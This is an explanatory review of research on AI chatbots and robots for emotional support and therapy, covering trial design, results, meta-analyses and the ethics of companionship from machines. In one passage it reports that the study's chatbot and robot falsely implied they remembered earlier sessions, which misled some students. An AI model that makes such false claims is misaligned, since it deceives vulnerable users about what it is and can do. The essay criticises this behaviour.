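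Giving people a choice seems to matter more than whether their partner is labelled human or AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather tell a human stranger or an AI about a recent emotional experience. They then randomly assigned each person a human or AI partner, told them which it was, and let the two exchange messages for five minutes. The main analysis covered 944 people. Those who had chosen the AI and got it rated the conversation much higher than everyone else did. Those who had wanted a human but got the AI rated its empathy no higher than others rated a human's.

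An automated judge rated the AI's replies equally empathic in both groups, so the difference probably came from the people. The researchers randomly assigned people's partners but not their preferences, and people who choose an AI may enjoy talking to one. Even so, among people who wanted a human, those who got an AI were slightly more satisfied than those who got a human.

In Shi's studies, between 63% and 76% of people chose the AI over the stranger. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* seems to contradict this. Shi and colleagues point out that the earlier study involved a single reply rather than a conversation, and that people may worry more about being judged in a conversation. In another of their studies, where "human" could have meant a friend or a therapist, more people preferred a human. Asking whether people want "a human" is too vague to guide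 a service, because it matters which human is on offer.

These experiments are all short, and most tested healthy adults online. They measure how people feel about a message when they receive it. An alliance takes weeks to form, and over that time a patient may become more or less bothered that no person is there.

### A robot, a chatbot and a worksheet

A robot is a machine with a body, so comparing it with a chatbot can help test whether the body matters. *LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2024) reports such a comparison at the University of Southern California. For 15 days, 38 students did CBT exercises at home with a robot, a chatbot or a worksheet on a web page. Only the first eight days were compulsory.

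The robot, Blossom, is a small crocheted figure that sits on a desk. GPT-3.5 generated the replies for the robot and the chatbot, and the students typed their answers to both. Blossom also read its replies aloud, tilted its head while speaking, and raised and lowered it between replies as if breathing.

| | Robot (14 students) | Chatbot (12) | Worksheet (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distress on day 1 | 67.4 | 53.5 | 64.1 |
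| Fall in distress by day 15 | 8.8 | About 1.7 | 17.8 |
| Compulsory days with a significant fall in anxiety after the session | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Average days of use in the optional week | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.1 |

Distress fell by a statistically significant amount with the robot and the worksheet, but not with the chatbot. Kian and colleagues suggest that the chatbot had the "worst of both worlds", with neither the clinical track record of worksheets nor the robot's physical presence. That conclusion is too strong for this study. A significant result for the robot and a non-significant one for the chatbot don't show a significant difference between them, and with so few students, their ranges overlap widely.

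The chatbot group also began with less distress, which left less room to improve. Kian and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because the 14-point difference wasn't statistically significant, but in groups this small a difference of that size can still matter. The chatbot students were also significantly less anxious than the robot students before their first session. When the researchers adjusted for anxiety before each session, the robot and the chatbot did about equally well. Compared with the worksheet, anxiety afterwards was 6.3 points lower with the robot and 6.7 points lower with the chatbot.

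Distress fell most among students who used the worksheet, which had no body, voice or conversation. This study gives little support to the idea that therapy exercises need a body.

The students' conversations give a better argument for the robot. Kian, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, analysed transcripts from 26 students, apparently the robot and chatbot groups of the same study. Trained annotators counted how often a student revealed intimate opinions, judgements or emotions. The share of such replies rose from 27% on the first day to 42% on the last with the robot, but fell from 20% to 12% with the chatbot. Confiding in a helper is part of many therapies, so a robot that encourages it could be useful over a longer treatment, although confiding more didn't clearly lead to a better result in the two weeks of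 this study.

In interviews, the students described the chatbot and the robot quite differently. One said of the chatbot, "There is nobody there. It's just a bot," while one said the robot was "like a friend or a pet". Students with the chatbot or the worksheet gave a lack of accountability as a reason for skipping sessions. Students with the robot didn't give this reason, and some said seeing it on the desk reminded them to start. But they didn't use the robot more than the other group used the chatbot, and one thought such a cute robot had less authority than a licensed therapist.

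Even if the robot had clearly done better, its body might not have been the reason, because only the robot had a voice. Including a chatbot that speaks would have separated the effects of voice and body. Blossom's body also does very little; it can attract attention but can't steady someone who is about to fall.

### Care that needs more than talk

A chatbot could adjust the exercises for the woman with the broken hip, but it couldn't hold her elbow on the stairs. A physiotherapist can also see that she is putting all her weight on her other leg, which she can't tell a chatbot if she hasn't noticed it herself.

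Much of the care of frail people requires a body. Somebody has to lift them, wash them and help them to the toilet. A hand on the shoulder can comfort a person who no longer follows conversation. A visitor can notice the smell of gas or spoiled food, or a bruise that nobody has mentioned. If the 88-year-old man with a failing heart has collapsed in the kitchen, he needs someone who can get into his home and help him.

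Automated telephone calls show how much talk alone can do. South Korea's CareCall, which now phones isolated older people, began with the much narrower job of checking for symptoms during the COVID-19 pandemic. *CareCall* (2020) describes a system that made twice-daily calls to people in Korea and Japan who had been in contact with a patient, asking yes-or-no questions about symptoms such as fever. The telephone suited older people, since only 37.8% of Koreans over 70 had a smartphone in 2018. In the city of Seongnam, the system wrongly reported symptoms in 0.9% of cases and missed them in one case.

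Those figures are good, but the task was easy. A person with a fever usually knows it, and the system only had to understand "yes" or "no". Checking on an isolated man is harder because he may not know what is wrong or may not want to say. He may say he has eaten when he hasn't, to avoid a fuss. A neighbour at the door would see his swollen ankles and yesterday's dinner still on the table.

An unanswered call is also useful, because it may mean that he has fallen. But it helps him only if it alerts someone who will check on him quickly enough. A fall detector or a camera would catch some of what the call misses, but it would give him somewhat less privacy and would still need someone to respond. So however well the software talks, the help such a service can provide is limited by the number of people available to visit.

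He and the system could still form an alliance around goals that talk can achieve. They might agree, for example, that he will take his tablets every morning and ring his sister on Sundays. But if he also expects the system to look after him, he has misunderstood what it can do.

### Whether company from a machine deceives

Many older people might welcome a daily call. *Navigating Privacy and Trust* (2025) cites a 2023 American poll of 2,563 older adults, in which one in three reported feeling isolated. The main ethical objection to giving them a machine for company is that it deceives them. As with empathy in a clinic, the comfort may depend on a false belief that somebody cares. If a lonely man is comforted by that belief, the people who arranged his calls have taken advantage of his mistake, and this is worse if he is frail or confused and so less able to correct it.

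The obvious reply is to tell him at the start of each call that the voice is a computer. The label experiments partly support this, since people still felt comforted when they knew an AI was the source.

But people don't always take the information in. In Festor's second experiment, every page repeated whether the advice came from a human or an AI, and 103 of 616 people still failed a check on which they had been told. Some of them were probably careless. The participants were mostly young or middle-aged, though, and the task took only about eleven minutes. A man with dementia may have forgotten by the middle of the call whether he is talking to a human or an AI.

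A lonely man may also know that he is talking to a machine and still be wrong about what it does. The students in Los Angeles knew, but both the robot and the chatbot sometimes referred to earlier sessions or suggested talking about something next time. Neither kept any memory between sessions, yet some students believed that the system remembered them. The same mistake could be more painful for a lonely man who thinks the voice has been wondering how his hospital visit went. Telling him that it is a computer doesn't correct that belief, so the system also has to avoid making false claims.

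Another reply is that the comfort is real whatever he believes, and that nobody calls it deception when people enjoy novels or talk to their cats. That comparison holds only if he is playing along, rather than relying on something that isn't there. He might stop ringing his sister because somebody already calls every day, or lie on the floor waiting for the voice to notice that he sounded unwell. His family could ask what he would do differently if he fully understood what was calling him. The deception is slight if he would change nothing, but it has harmed him considerably if he would ask his daughter to visit more often.

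Defenders of the calls also say that without them, people would often have nobody. That is true for some people now, and refusing them a call on principle would be cruel. But the calls may also influence families and councils, whose decisions partly determine how many people visit in future. *Navigating Privacy and Trust* describes family carers who feel guilty about an older relative's loneliness. A daughter who feels less guilty because a machine rings her father every day may visit him less, without anyone intending it.

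The calls may also change what he wants. In another study by Shi and colleagues, 981 people talked to ChatGPT daily for 28 days, and those who discussed personal matters came to prefer AI more and humans less for such conversations. Human contact can have the opposite effect. In the five-minute experiments, about 62% of the people who talked to a human stranger had said beforehand that they would rather talk to an AI, but afterwards only 45.5% wanted an AI next time. Among those who talked to an AI, the figure rose slightly, from about 68% to 70.1%.

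Those people weren't isolated or frail, and people who say they would talk to a stranger don't always do it. Still, a man who says in a survey that he is happy with his machine may not have talked to anyone else for a while. A service could reasonably offer him a weekly call from a volunteer before concluding that he prefers the machine.

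## Judging the trials of therapy chatbots

Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, gave the chatbot Wysa to people in London who were waiting for therapy. After 12 weeks, their average score on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire had improved by 2.62 points. In Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues' *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (2026), Israeli students who used a chatbot called Kai for 12 weeks improved by only 0.92 points. Yet the Kai trial counts as a success and the Wysa trial doesn't, because the people without a chatbot in London improved by 2.59 points, almost as much as the Wysa users, while the Israeli students on a waiting list got worse by 0.99.

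The comparison group is therefore a good place to start reading a trial, but several other things can also change what the result means.

| What to check | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What the comparison group received | Beating a waiting list shows only that the chatbot is better than waiting. An activity that takes as much time and attention is a harder test. |
| How much people used the chatbot | An average can hide people who never opened it, and researchers may have reminded or paid people to use it. |
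| Who was working behind it | If clinicians read the conversations and step in, the trial tests the chatbot and the clinicians together. |
| How many people left | Those who still answer at the end may be the ones it suited. |
| Who judged the improvement | People who rate their own symptoms usually know whether they had the chatbot, and may hope or want to say that it worked. |
| Who paid, and who works for the maker | Money can influence which comparison researchers choose and which results they emphasise. |

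A waiting list is a particularly weak comparison. People who volunteer for help and then have to wait may feel disappointed or may delay dealing with the problem, and either would make the chatbot look better than it is. Dropout can mislead just as badly when a study has no comparison group. In the study of Clare, for example, Schäfer and colleagues could follow only 21 of 348 active users for eight weeks.

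### From Woebot to Therabot

Woebot's first trial used a slightly better comparison than a waiting list. In 2017, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile gave 34 students Woebot for two weeks and gave another 36 an e-book about depression. Depression fell significantly with Woebot but not with the e-book, while anxiety fell in both groups. The e-book controls for the hope that comes with receiving something, but not for the daily attention of being asked how one feels. The students also rated their own symptoms, Darcy had founded the company that made Woebot, and two weeks is too short to show that an improvement lasts.

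A product can also be discontinued before a trial of it is published. *Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety* (Ajayi, Kueper and colleagues, 2026) reports another randomised trial of Woebot, published in October 2026, the year after the chatbot's maker discontinued it.

Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, the generative chatbot from Dartmouth College, in a 2025 trial and published the results in the journal *NEJM AI*. According to a summary by C4TBH, a research centre at Dartmouth, they used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults who had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 people to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could continue without prompts for another four.

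*Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that average depression scores fell by 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 on the waiting list after four weeks, and by 7.93 and 4.22 after eight weeks. Therabot therefore lowered depression by about 3.5 points more than waiting did. But by the eighth week, people on the waiting list had improved more than half as much as Therabot's users.

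Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* reports that symptoms fell by 51% among users with depression, 31% among those with anxiety and 19% among those with eating disorders. These figures include all the change in symptoms after people started using Therabot, but roughly half of the improvement in depression would probably have happened without it.

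Still, Therabot's 3.5 points is a good result, close to the 3.3 points by which guided online courses beat waiting lists in Karyotaki's analysis. But it comes from a single trial, so it doesn't show that Therabot is better than a guided course.

Staff also read Therabot's conversations. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, 13 times. That makes 28 interventions for 106 users, or about one for every four, though some users may have needed several. If a clinic offered Therabot with nobody reading the conversations, it would be offering a treatment the trial didn't test. The result also doesn't extend to companion chatbots. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), Heinz and colleagues point out that nobody has trained or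 evaluated those products for clinical symptoms.

In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), the researcher Nicholas Jacobson calls the results comparable to those of outpatient cognitive therapy. But nobody in the trial saw a therapist, so the comparison depends on studies of other patients. Participants used Therabot for an average of six hours, which Jacobson equates with about eight therapy sessions. They used it on 24 days, for about 15 minutes each day. This is a different treatment from a weekly appointment, and it may suit some people better and others worse.

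The average alliance score should be read with the same caution, because individual scores varied widely. Users gave Therabot an average of 3.59, between Woebot's 3.36 and Clare's 3.76, and C4TBH describes this as similar to outpatient psychotherapy. But the standard deviation was 1.27, a large spread on a five-point scale. If the scores followed a roughly normal curve, about one user in six gave Therabot less than 2.3. Many users therefore probably formed a strong alliance with it, while a fair number formed hardly any.

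Dartmouth built Therabot, ran the trial and paid for it. A university has less to gain from a good result than a company does, but the finding would be much more convincing if an independent team repeated it with a stronger comparison group. C4TBH recommends an active control and a comparison with the same amount of in-person therapy.

### The Kai trial

The Kai trial was much larger and also compared the chatbot with a human treatment. Shoshani and colleagues randomly assigned distressed university students to 12 weeks with Kai, 12 weekly sessions of group therapy led by a psychologist, or a waiting list. Kai works inside WhatsApp or iMessage and combines open conversation with exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, mindfulness and several other approaches. It prompts users in the morning and evening and keeps a memory of earlier conversations. The trial excluded students who were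 acutely suicidal or psychotic, already in therapy, or taking psychiatric medication.

Two papers describe what is almost certainly the same trial. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, April 2026) covers 995 students, and *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (July 2026) covers 977. The papers have the same eight authors, and each describes a trial that began in April 2025, with the same three treatments and an average age of 23.1. Kai's advantage over group therapy on anxiety is 2.17 points in the April paper and 2.10 in the July one. A reviewer who counted two trials with 1,972 students would count nearly everyone twice. The July paper doesn't explain why it has 18 fewer students, and each paper presents its own figures as the numbers randomised.

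The July paper gives the average scores before and after the 12 weeks:

| Measure | Kai | Group therapy | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 7.22 to 6.31 (−0.91) | 7.47 to 8.65 (+1.18) | 7.50 to 8.66 (+1.16) |
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 7.64 to 6.72 (−0.92) | 8.15 to 7.88 (−0.27) | 7.91 to 8.90 (+0.99) |
| Trauma symptoms (short PCL-5) | 4.25 to 3.51 (−0.74) | 4.39 to 3.81 (−0.58) | 4.57 to 4.04 (−0.53) |
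| Well-being (WHO-5, higher is better) | 54.86 to 61.40 (+6.54) | 52.39 to 53.10 (+0.71) | 52.95 to 50.39 (−2.56) |

Kai's users improved by an average of 0.91 points on anxiety, while the group therapy participants got worse by 1.18. That decline accounts for 56% of the 2.09-point gap between the two groups. Comparing Kai with the waiting list gives almost the same result. The anxiety scale runs from 0 to 21, so most people would hardly notice an improvement of 0.91 points.

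The rest of the gap may reflect a real benefit. A comparison group is meant to show what would have happened anyway, so if all the students were becoming more anxious, a treatment that stopped this helped them. They had reason to become more anxious, because the 12 weeks included June 2025, when Israel and Iran were at war. But a war would probably increase trauma symptoms too, and these fell in all three groups. So it isn't clear why the students without Kai got worse, and the same advantage might not appear in a calmer year.

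The group therapy result is even harder to explain. Students attended 10.3 of the 12 sessions on average, and 91.1% called them helpful, yet their anxiety rose as much as that of students who received nothing. The trial therefore shows that Kai did better than a group therapy with no apparent effect on anxiety, which is much less impressive than matching a therapy that works. The groups had about 20 members and followed a partly fixed programme. Even if the psychologist said nothing, each student could have spoken for only about four and a half minutes on average in a 90-minute session, while a student using Kai didn't have to share the conversation with anyone.

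Group therapy helped with depression, compared with waiting. Kai's advantage over group therapy on depression was 0.65 points, which didn't meet the trial's threshold for significance after adjustment for testing several outcomes.

The recovery figures look more dramatic. In the July paper, 52 of the 92 Kai users who began with an anxiety score of at least 10 ended below 10, compared with only 10 of 96 in group therapy and 8 of 110 on the waiting list. But a student who goes from 10 to 9 counts as recovered, just like one who goes from 18 to 3. The waiting-list figure is also oddly low. Symptoms fluctuate, and some people above any cut-off will usually drop below it without treatment. For trauma symptoms, 25 of 46 students on the waiting list dropped below the cut-off.

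Both treatments seem to have taken about the same amount of time, though the time spent on Kai is less certain than the paper's decimal figures imply. Kai's users spent an estimated 82 minutes a week on it, or about 16 hours over the trial, compared with about 15 hours of group sessions. The estimate seems to have been calculated from the text rather than measured, because every usage time in the paper equals the number of words that students wrote, divided by 20. It also implies unusually long messages. If the average of 221 messages covers the whole trial, each message was about 89 words long, which is a lot for WhatsApp. Still, these students clearly used Kai a good deal, and 61% were still active in week 12.

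Dropout is a smaller problem here than in most studies of chatbots. The July paper lists all 977 students at week 12, and its methods section doesn't mention estimating any missing answers. Such complete data would be remarkable, though the students received academic credit for taking part. Three months later, 629 of them (64.4%) answered again. Kai's advantage over group therapy on anxiety was 1.58 points at that follow-up, so the benefit seems to have lasted among those who replied.

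Kai also had licensed clinicians on call, who reviewed messages that software had flagged for signs of acute distress and could contact the student directly. EurekAlert!, a site that carries universities' press releases, describes a human support team available around the clock. The July paper doesn't report how often anyone stepped in. It may have been rare in such a large and fairly healthy group, but a university that wanted the same results would have to provide the same support.

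All the results come from the students' own answers, and the students knew which treatment they had. The lead author also has a stake in Kai. HCPLive, a medical news site, describes Shoshani as chief psychologist at Kai.ai, and The Jerusalem Post reports that the researchers collaborated with the platform. The July paper lists only university affiliations for its authors. According to the paper, a research assistant with no ties to the company randomly assigned students to groups, and the data analysts didn't know who was in which group. These are good precautions, but they can't correct for any students who rated their symptoms more favourably because they liked the app.

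The July paper calls the trial pre-registered, but the researchers registered it on 12 May 2025, a month after data collection started. In the strict sense, pre-registration means publicly recording the plan before the study begins. No participant could have finished the 12 weeks by the time the trial was registered, though, so the researchers couldn't have chosen their outcomes to fit the results.

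The three groups hardly differed in trauma symptoms. The students began with an average score of 4.40, and people their age typically score about 4, so most had little trauma to treat and the trial could hardly have shown a benefit. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* suggests that Kai may help with general distress but not with trauma. That may be true, but this result is weak evidence for it, and we can learn almost nothing from it about people with post-traumatic stress disorder. The result does count slightly against the suspicion that Kai's users simply reported improvement on everything, because then their trauma scores should have fallen further than the other groups' scores.

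The researchers randomized which treatment students received, but not how strong their alliance was or how lonely they were. The findings that students with a stronger alliance improved more and that lonelier students used Kai more are therefore only correlations.

### Two trials that found no benefit

Meinert and colleagues planned to recruit 480 people for the Wysa trial, enough to detect a 2-point difference on the PHQ-9 after allowing for dropout. They screened 2,161 patients whom the NHS had referred for talking therapy, invited 625, and obtained consent from 99. Delays in approval and a fixed end to the funding cut recruitment from seven months to four and a half. They randomised 76 people to Wysa or the comparison group in a 2:1 ratio, and 46 completed the follow-up (30 in the Wysa group and 16 in the comparison group).

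The two groups improved by nearly the same amount (2.62 and 2.59 points), but they were too small for this to be firm evidence that Wysa does nothing. After adjustment for starting scores, the Wysa group ended 0.28 points worse than the comparison group, with a 95% interval from 2.82 points better to 3.37 points worse. The trial would probably not have detected a benefit nearly as large as Therabot's, or a moderate harm. For anxiety, the comparison group improved more (3.71 points against 2.32), but that difference is just as uncertain.

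The Wysa trial also used a tougher comparison than the Therabot and Kai trials. Everyone started on a waiting list, but over the next 12 weeks both groups averaged almost six therapy sessions. The trial therefore tested whether Wysa added anything to therapy, while the other two only tested whether a chatbot was better than waiting. The therapy probably also explains why the London comparison group improved so much.

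Of the 30 people in the analysis who were given Wysa, 12 never used it. A researcher testing whether Wysa can work might exclude them, but a clinic deciding whether to buy it should count them, because some of its own patients won't open it either. The four people who agreed to an interview all found the conversation limited, predictable and repetitive. One got what they wanted "about 30% of the time". This version of Wysa used a predetermined library of content, so a generative chatbot might avoid that complaint, but some people might still never try it.

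At least one author is affiliated with Wysa, but the paper plainly reports no evidence that Wysa treats depression. A commercial tie is a good reason to check a result but isn't enough reason to assume the result is wrong.

The other disappointing result, reported in November 2026, comes from a much stronger trial. Norell and colleagues, writing in *JAMA Network Open*, tested Rosie, a generative chatbot for pregnant women and new parents. They enrolled 400 people from racial and ethnic minorities across the United States and gave half Rosie. The others joined a book club that sent them a children's book every month. A year later, as Gallagher reports, the difference between the groups was only 0.10 points on the GAD-7 anxiety questionnaire (interval −0.77 to 0.96) and −0.23 on the PHQ-9 (−1.05 to 0.59); negative numbers favour Rosie. The groups also didn't differ significantly in emergency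 visits, postpartum check-ups, contraception or sleep.

These intervals are narrow enough to make it unlikely that Rosie lowered depression by much more than 1 point on average, whereas the Wysa interval rules out very little. A year is also far longer than the eight weeks of the Therabot trial.

But few of these participants needed treatment. At the start, the median score was 2 for anxiety and 3 for depression, so half of them had almost no symptoms, and someone who scores 2 can't improve by 3 points. Power, a directory of clinical trials, describes Rosie as a source of health information about pregnancy and infant care, so it isn't a therapist either. The trial shows fairly clearly that such a chatbot doesn't make a largely healthy group less depressed, but it isn't a reason to reject Therabot's result among people who were ill.

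The Rosie trial also shows why use is a poor measure of benefit. Of the people who had Rosie, 98.4% asked it at least one question, but the researchers paid 50 cents per question, up to $45. People who used it more were also more anxious, by 1.63 points on the GAD-7. Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, notes that anxious people may have asked more questions, or the answers may have made them more anxious. Participants who were pregnant when they joined reported more complications if they had Rosie. Norell and colleagues caution that these participants may have learned to recognise symptoms, or the difference may be due to chance.

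The book club may have helped as well. It included optional contact with the study's staff, which Norell and colleagues suggest could have reduced the difference between the groups. If a monthly book club with occasional staff contact helps new mothers as much as a chatbot does, a health service might reasonably choose the book club.

### Pooling the trials

Researchers can average such results in a meta-analysis, but the four recent trials show how much the average depends on which trials they include.

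| Chatbot | Depression at the start | Compared with | Chatbot's advantage on depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot, 4 weeks | Many with clinical symptoms | Waiting list | 3.50 points |
| Kai, 12 weeks | Mild on average (7.90) | Waiting list | 1.91 points |
| Kai, 12 weeks | Mild on average (7.90) | Group therapy | 0.65 points |
| Wysa, 12 weeks | Moderate on average (11.6) | Usual care, including therapy | None (0.28 worse after adjustment) |
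| Rosie, 12 months | Very low (median 3) | Children's book club | 0.23 points |

Earlier reviews were encouraging. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, a review of other reviews, cites a standardised mean difference of 0.61 for depression, a medium-to-large effect, and similar figures from trials of the chatbots Woebot, Wysa and Youper. The effects on anxiety were small or not significant.

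The latest review of generative chatbots, in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, pooled 20 randomised trials and found much smaller effects. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) reported the results on 30 November 2026. The chatbots reduced depression by 0.21 standard deviations (interval 0.02 to 0.41) and anxiety by 0.14 (−0.02 to 0.31). If scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, have a standard deviation of 5 points, a reduction of 0.21 is about 1 point.

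Even this small benefit for depression is uncertain. When the reviewers pooled the trials with a more cautious method, which tends to widen the interval if trials disagree, the interval ran from −0.04 to 0.46 and so included zero. They rated 14 of the 20 trials at high risk of bias and only two at low risk. They estimated that 63% of the variation in results reflected real differences between the trials rather than chance, so the average of 0.21 may not describe any of the chatbots well.

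The figure is close to the corrected one of 0.22 for much simpler software, the unguided online courses in *Exploring the Role of Persuasive Design*. The match is only rough because the two reviews used different comparison groups, but it fits Yesil's point that nobody has shown whether generative replies add anything to the standard therapeutic advice they contain.

The review found that generative chatbots engaged people more and showed more empathy than scripted ones, but did not find that they formed stronger alliances than other conversational programs. Fluent replies may strengthen an alliance less than designers hope. Or the questionnaire may be unable to detect a difference, since many people already give scripted chatbots top scores for the bond.

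The fall from 0.61 to 0.21 doesn't show that generative chatbots work less well than scripted ones, because the size of the effect depends on what a chatbot is compared with. A trial against a waiting list tests whether a chatbot is better than nothing, but a trial against another chatbot compares it with something that may already help, so two equally good chatbots would produce a difference of zero. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, criticize earlier reviews for often mixing different comparison groups, ages, treatments and outcomes. Sorting the trials more strictly leaves few to pool. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, searched nine databases up to August 2026 and included ten studies.

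Reviews can have commercial ties too. *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention* (Hang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists a Beijing company, Lingxin AI, among its author affiliations. That doesn't discredit the analysis, but reviewers use judgement when choosing which trials to include, just as researchers do when choosing a comparison group for a trial.

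Researchers can find out what a therapeutic design adds by comparing a therapy chatbot with a general-purpose one. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) is a pilot study that randomly assigned 185 adults to a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, to ChatGPT, or to questionnaires alone. This design is better than a waiting-list trial because people in both chatbot groups get conversation, attention and something new to try. But with about 60 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation, more than twice the pooled effect on depression of 0.21. A trial would need about 360 people in each group, slightly more than the Kai trial had, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.21.

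## Checking whether a stronger alliance improves outcomes

In human therapy, patients who rate the alliance highly tend to do better. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) pooled 295 groups of patients, about 30,000 people, and found an average correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome (95% interval 0.256 to 0.299). The correlation did not differ significantly between CBT, psychodynamic therapy and other common types, though it was weaker among people with substance use or eating disorders. Only 2% of the correlations were negative.

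Squaring the correlation of 0.278 gives the share of the variation in outcomes that goes with variation in alliance, which is about 8%. The other 92% goes with other things, such as how ill people were, what else happened in their lives, and errors in the questionnaires. Even so, of 100 patients whose alliance is in the top half, about 59 would also be in the top half for outcome, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

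An alliance could help by keeping people engaged in their treatment. Flückiger and colleagues print part of a session with an anxious man who calls his thought diary "damned silly stuff". His therapist asks whether the diary or the thoughts are silly, rather than repeating the instruction to keep the diary. The man turns out to be afraid of taking an honest look at his younger, wilder self. The therapist also asks whether his wife reads the diary, and suggests they might go in steps. Without that conversation, he might well have stopped writing and lost any benefit from the diary.

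### Other explanations for the correlation

The correlation could also arise without the alliance helping at all. The most troublesome possibility is reverse causation, where improvement strengthens the alliance. Suppose the anxious man starts sleeping better in the third week because a noisy neighbour has moved out. He feels hopeful, gives his therapist top marks in the fifth week, and ends therapy much less anxious. The alliance he rated didn't cause his improvement, even though he rated it before therapy ended.

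If patients often rated the alliance higher because they had already improved, ratings from late in therapy would correlate more strongly with the outcome than early ones, because by then patients would know whether they were better. The correlation is 0.30 for ratings near the end and 0.22 for ratings in the first five sessions. This difference is consistent with reverse causation but doesn't prove it, since any two measurements taken close together tend to correlate more. The early figure is the safer guide to whether an alliance predicts recovery, and it corresponds to only about 5% of the variation in outcomes.

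Another problem is shared method, where the same person fills in both questionnaires. Someone who tends to give favourable answers will report both a good alliance and a good recovery. This seems to explain only a little of the correlation, which was 0.25 when patients judged the outcome and 0.22 when independent observers did.

Prior expectations may matter more, because a patient who is sure that therapy will work may both warm to the therapist quickly and try harder. Researchers usually deal with this by adjusting for what patients were like at the start and how much they improved early on. In 66 studies that reported the correlation between alliance and outcome with and without adjustment, adjusting lowered it from 0.25 to 0.22, which was not a significant drop. This is good evidence that early improvement doesn't explain the whole correlation, but researchers can only adjust for what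 they have measured.

Within-person studies handle expectations better because they compare each patient with herself rather than with other patients. For example, researchers ask whether a hopeful patient improves more after a session in which she rated the alliance 4.8 than after one she rated 4.2. Her general hopefulness is the same on both occasions, so it can't explain the difference. If she also reports her symptoms before each session, researchers can check whether the high rating merely followed a good week. Flückiger and colleagues cite several session-by-session studies in which a stronger alliance came before an improvement. Something that changes from week to week, such as a new job, could still have caused both.

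They conclude that the alliance is a "moderate causal facilitative factor", then add, more carefully, that this kind of evidence can't establish cause the way an experiment would. They consider an experiment impossible because assigning patients to a poor alliance would be unethical and because a therapist can't create an alliance alone. Software removes part of this obstacle, since a programmer can switch a chatbot's friendliness on or off.

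### From remote therapy to an app

The correlation between alliance and outcome doesn't consistently shrink as the therapist becomes less present, as it should if an alliance needed presence to help. In *The association between quality of therapeutic alliance and treatment outcomes in teletherapy*, Aafjes-van Doorn and colleagues (2024) pooled 34 groups of people who had therapy by video or telephone. The correlation was 0.15 (0.07 to 0.24), about half the figure for therapy in person. They suggest that the therapist may have less influence at a distance. But Flückiger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.275 in a separate set of 23 groups, most of which took CBT courses over the internet. A therapist who mainly sends written comments is less present than one on a video call, so distance alone can't explain the lower figure for video and telephone.

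In the video and telephone studies, the correlation between alliance and outcome was larger when researchers measured the alliance late and when patients judged their own outcome. Reverse causation, in which improvement strengthens the alliance, would produce the first pattern. Shared method, in which the same patients rate both the alliance and the outcome, would produce the second.

CanRelax, the relaxation app for people with cancer, has a scripted chatbot, Lumy, and no therapist. Schläpfer and colleagues compared the alliance that its 117 users reported at week 4 with their distress at week 10. The users' average age was 56, five in six were women, and most were still in treatment. Their average distress, which they rated from 0 to 45, fell from 16.2 at the start to 11.9 at week 10.

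People with a stronger alliance at week 4 had slightly lower distress scores at week 10. The partial correlation was −0.18 after adjusting for starting distress, age, sex and expectations of the app.

| Part of the alliance at week 4 | Partial correlation with distress at week 10 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task | −0.20 | −0.37 to −0.01 |
| Goal | −0.19 | −0.37 to −0.01 |
| Bond | −0.10 | −0.27 to 0.09 |
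| Total | −0.18 | −0.35 to 0.00 |

Users rated the bond highest, but it was the part least related to how they felt later. Schläpfer and colleagues suggest that agreement on goals and tasks may be the basis of a successful treatment, while a strong bond may be a result of feeling better. That is plausible, but the three intervals overlap almost completely, and many users gave the bond top marks, which would weaken any correlation with it. These data from 117 people are not enough for a designer to conclude that the bond is useless.

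Expectations don't seem to explain the link between alliance and distress. The correlation was −0.15 after adjusting for starting distress alone, and it strengthened slightly after also adjusting for expectations, age and sex. Reverse causation is harder to rule out because the analysis doesn't adjust for any improvement in the first four weeks. The analysis also excluded 160 people who had too little follow-up data. Schläpfer and colleagues attribute about 5% of the change in distress to the alliance, but squaring the correlation of 0.18 gives about 3%.

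| Setting | People | Correlation | Share of variation | Of 100 people in the top half for alliance, number expected in the top half for outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person | About 30,000 | 0.278 | 8% | 59 |
| Internet therapy, mostly CBT courses | 1,178 | 0.275 | 8% | 59 |
| Video or telephone | 4,862 | 0.15 | 2% | 55 |
| CanRelax, no therapist | 117 | 0.18 | 3% | 56 |

The last column assumes that scores follow a normal curve, and the CanRelax figure is only roughly comparable because of its adjustments.

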